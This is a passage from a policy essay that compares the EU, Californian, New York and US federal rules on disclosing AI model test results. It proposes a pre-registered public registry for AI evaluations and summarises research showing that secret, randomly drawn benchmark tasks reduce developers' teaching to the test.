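A lesser-known part of the Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build products on their models enough information to understand the models' "capabilities and limitations". A hospital software company could use this requirement to ask how often a model misreads a prescription. However, the Act doesn't prescribe a test for ordinary weaknesses like this, and a developer may be able to comply by writing that its model sometimes makes mistakes.

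California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on the developer's own promises. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risk, roughly the risk of an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of the assessments it made under that framework and their results, so a developer with an undemanding framework has little to report. It may redact trade secrets and dangerous details, but it must describe and justify what it removes and keep the full version for five years.

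New York's legislature at first went further. In June 2025 it passed a version of the RAISE Act that required developers to keep enough detail about their safety tests for an outsider to repeat them. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the law close to California's before she signed it that December.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would take the choice of test away from developers. The Department of Energy would run an evaluation programme, and developers could not release an advanced model without taking part. The bill is aimed at dangers such as loss of control and use as a weapon. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the same month, would let people harmed by an AI product sue its developer, including for breaking an express promise about the product.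 Suits over broken promises would cover some weak products, but like advertising law, they depend on what the developer promised.

None of these rules clearly requires a developer to publish a finding that its coding tool slows experienced programmers down, as METR found for early-2025 tools. Such a finding is unrelated to catastrophic risk, and the developer could avoid an advertising violation by never claiming a particular speed-up. If a developer tested ten models and released one, most of the rules would not require it to tell the public about the other nine. California does, however, require large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

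For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California. If a bad result would lose the developer $20 million in sales, only the EU fine is large enough to outweigh that loss by itself. But the EU fine applies only to breaches of the Act, so it doesn't deter the developer from withholding results that the Act lets it keep private.

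### A federal test that outsiders can't inspect

The US voluntary framework came from an order President Trump issued in June 2026. The White House finished it by the August 1 deadline but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the framework gives the government a 30-day preview of leading models, and that its benchmarks and the thresholds for deciding which models it covers are classified. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework tests models' hacking abilities, so there is no sign that it would measure whether an office assistant works as advertised.

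OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the White House framework for testing AI models. Smaller companies and developers of open models mostly did not get to see it. More than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish it, arguing that secrecy entrenches the largest developers (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). The framework was still unavailable in September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

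The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the records and received 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) shows some of these pages. The administration agreed in September to produce more records but later refused to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

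There is a good case for keeping a hacking test's questions secret, but not its rules. Customers would need to know which developers had agreed to the test, whether the government shared the results with anyone, and what happened to a developer that declined. Otherwise they wouldn't know whose result was missing, so they couldn't treat a missing result as bad news.

A government tester may also face pressure. The federal centre for AI testing (CAISSI) is an independent division of the Commerce Department. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An administration could be tempted to use the test results to promote or punish a company.

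In October, the administration announced that all AI companies must immediately notify the government of incidents and fix them, Curi reported. Incident reports can expose weaknesses that nobody tested for, but only after they have caused damage.

### A registry for AI evaluations

A public registry could cover the ordinary shortfalls that these laws miss. The developer would record a test before running it, as drug companies do with their trials. Suppose a developer wants to advertise that its model can process suppliers' invoices. Its entry might look like this:

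| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To support the claim that the model can process invoices without human help |
| Model | The exact version, with the safeguards customers will get |
| Test | 400 invoices, drawn at random from a private set of 5,000 that an outside body holds |
| Main measure | The share of invoices with every field correct |
| Settings | The standard prompt, one attempt per invoice and at most 50 cents of computing |
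| Other versions tried | Eleven, each with its score on the same measure |
| Deadline | 30 days after release or 12 months after the test, whichever comes first |
| Interests | The developer paid the outside body a fixed fee in advance |

Most of these fields follow the advice in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) in a series from an international network of government AI testers. The advice is for evaluators to state the purpose, method, model version, settings, uncertainty and conflicts of interest. The registry would add a requirement to write most of this down before anyone has seen a score.

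Small choices made afterwards can make results impossible to compare. For a time, OpenAI reported results on 477 of the 500 tasks in a well-known programming test, and Anthropic once used 489. Both may have had sound technical reasons, but a reader who sees only the two percentages can't tell whether they did. An entry made in advance would fix the list of tasks, and the developer would have to explain any later change.

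The list of other versions lets readers consider how much luck may have raised the best version's score. If the best of the 12 versions gets 83% of the 400 invoices right, about 3 of those percentage points could be due to luck. The registry could require the developer to test that version again on 400 fresh invoices and advertise the new score.

Because of the deadline, a developer that shelves a disappointing version would still have to publish its score within a year. Until then, the entry could stay sealed, with only its date and a reference number visible, so that rivals don't learn what the developer is building.

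The developer could ask to redact an entry, but an independent reviewer would decide. California already requires developers to justify their redactions, but lets them decide what to redact. ISED suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for developers who need to fix a fault. For the invoice test, the reviewer might let the developer hide a prompt that took months to design. The score, the number of versions and the fact that something was redacted would stay public, because a bad score isn't a trade secret for this purpose.

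Penalties should make withholding a result cost the developer more than publishing a poor one. A poor score would carry no fine, although the developer would still lose sales. Suppose that publishing the invoice result would cost the developer $20 million in sales. If it missed the deadline instead, the registry would mark the entry overdue, and suspicious buyers would take away $8 million of business. The fine would have to exceed the remaining $12 million, or the developer would do better to withhold the result. At $10,000 a day, the American rate for missing drug-trial results, the fine would take 1,200 days to reach that sum. The regulator also has to impose the fine, which the drug registry's history suggests is far from certain.

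A developer could instead run the test in secret and register it only if the result is good, so no overdue mark would appear. If audits and employees exposed one such test in five, the fine would have to exceed $100 million to outweigh $20 million in lost sales. Protecting employees who report secret tests would make exposure more likely and allow a smaller fine.

Fines that large might persuade a developer to stop testing, so the registry should be paired with a requirement to test. One version would build on the reasonable-basis rule by requiring any advertisement that gives a figure for a model's performance to cite a registered test. Developers could avoid this requirement by giving no figures, so the largest ones would also have to run a short list of standard tests on every model they sell. An outside body would choose the tests, with advice from both customers and safety researchers.

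The FTC could encourage this without a new law by treating a registered result as good evidence for a claim. It could not safely promise to accept every such result, and its policy statement already warns that approval from an industry body does not automatically protect an advertiser. Large buyers, including governments, could also refuse to buy models that have no entry. Similarly, carmakers voluntarily take part in crash tests run by Euro NCAP, the European car-safety programme, because buyers look for the ratings. Manufacturers complained at first that no car could achieve the top score, but Volvo did so within months.

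### Why some tasks should be secret and random

If developers know exactly what is on a standard test, they will improve their models on those tasks and may neglect the rest. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, analyses this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator wants a model that does well on every task that matters to society but knows of only some of them. The developer wants a high score and may know about tasks the evaluator has missed.

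If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer gains nothing by working on any task outside it. Truong and colleagues prove that when a fixed list omits some tasks, no scoring method can guarantee the best model for society.

Suppose the evaluator keeps its list of tasks private and draws one at random after the developer has finished the model. The developer then has to prepare for every task it thinks might come up, possibly including some the evaluator has never heard of. Its best strategy is to maximise its average score, weighting each task by how likely it thinks that task is to appear.

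How well this works depends on what the developer expects. Let μ be the true importance of each task, and π the developer's beliefs about which task will appear. The loss to society, compared with the best possible model, is at most

4B × TV(μ, π),

where B is the largest possible gap between two models' scores on any task. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of weights. If three tasks have true weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the developer expects them with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, then TV is 0.1. With scores between 0 and 1, the loss is at most 0.4. That is a generous limit, and at a TV of 0.25 or more it rules out nothing. The useful part of the result is that the loss disappears when the developer's expectations match what society needs.

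A single random task gives a very noisy score, however. A model that is excellent at most things could draw the one task it can't do. The evaluator can average over k tasks instead, drawn from a private set of N. If the model's scores on those tasks have a standard deviation of σ, the variance of the average is

(σ²/k) × (N − k)/(N − 1).

A test with more tasks gives a more precise score, but the developer also learns more about the private set each time the evaluator reveals the tasks. In the model, the limit on society's loss after t rounds is proportional to kt/(kt + F), where F is the number of possible tasks. The table shows both effects for a private set of 400 tasks, a σ of 20 percentage points, 10,000 possible tasks and one test a month.

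| Tasks drawn each month | Typical error in the score | Growth of the loss limit after a year, as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 points | 0.1% |
| 25 | 3.9 points | 2.9% |
| 100 | 1.7 points | 10.7% |
| 400 | none from sampling | 32.4% |

With 25 tasks, a buyer could not reliably tell apart two models whose true averages differ by 3 points, at least if each were given a different sample of tasks. Giving both models the same tasks would cancel some of the noise. ISED gives a similar example with ordinary test questions. A model that gets 83 of 100 right has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival that gets 87 right may be no better. For the 400 invoices in the registry example, the interval would be roughly 79% to 87%.

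Truong and colleagues suggest that evaluators can safely reveal more about their tests if they keep correcting what the tests leave out. Evaluators can find these gaps through users' reports of failures and audits of which languages or skills a test covers. In the researchers' simulations, the worst combination was publishing every task and rarely updating the list, which they say is how many benchmarks work by default.

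The simulations used 48 AI models' answers to 13,542 questions in MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic knowledge. They reduced the questions to eight underlying skills and let the evaluator know only about tasks that used four of them. A simulated developer that knew about all eight, and had enough tasks to practise on, came close to the best result for society under the random test, but not under the published test, however many tasks the evaluator showed it. The strategies were calculated, so the simulations can't show that a real developer would broaden its training in response. A developer that knows as little as the evaluator would also broaden it less.

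A secret test also conflicts with the purpose of a registry, because outsiders can't check its questions. Truong and colleagues accept that private benchmarks can reduce public accountability. A registry could reduce this problem by recording a digital fingerprint of the private set before the draw. This is a short code calculated from a file, and even a small change to the file produces a different code. When the evaluator later retires and publishes the tasks, anyone could confirm that it had not swapped them after seeing a model's score. The test should also keep some published tasks, so that outsiders can repeat at least part of it.

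### Cost, danger and small firms

Developers would object to the cost. Running the model is the cheap part of an ordinary capability test. At 50 cents an invoice, testing 12 versions on 400 invoices would cost $2,400. Collecting 5,000 invoices and checking the correct answers would cost far more, but many developers could share them. Some safety tests, such as those built on unpublished software flaws, are expensive even when many developers share them, so the compulsory list should be short. A registry also needs staff to chase overdue entries and read redaction requests. If the government didn't pay for them, many test results would be missing.

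A better objection is that publishing test results could reveal hazardous details. A criminal might use a high score on a test of weapons knowledge to choose a model, and the questions themselves could be dangerous. The reviewer could let the developer publish a broad band, such as "below expert level", and send the exact score to a government body. A band would also hide a modest shortfall, but the public can probably accept that for weapons knowledge, since few legitimate customers choose a model for it. This exception should not extend to tests involving invoices.

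Developers could also comply with the registry without revealing much. A developer could register hundreds of easy tests to make the important one hard to find, or describe its main measure so loosely that almost any result would fit. The random tasks and the standard tests chosen by outsiders would make this harder, but they would not fix a test that measures the wrong thing. Epic, for example, scored its sepsis program against hospital billing codes, and registration would only have made this visible before hospitals bought the program. ISED also warns that overly rigid reporting rules can encourage gaming, which is a reason to let the standard tests change, with a clear note of when old and new scores stop being comparable.

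The paperwork would burden small firms more than it would OpenAI. A law could exempt them from the standard tests with a revenue threshold like California's, but it should still require them to support their own claims. Workado was not a large company, and its customers still needed accurate information. A small company that builds on someone else's model could cite the supplier's registered result if that test matches the use the company advertises. A registry entry that named the kind of text tested would have made Workado's mismatch obvious.

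The registry should also show which firms are exempt. Otherwise buyers could mistake a large developer that skipped a test for a small one that never had to take it.
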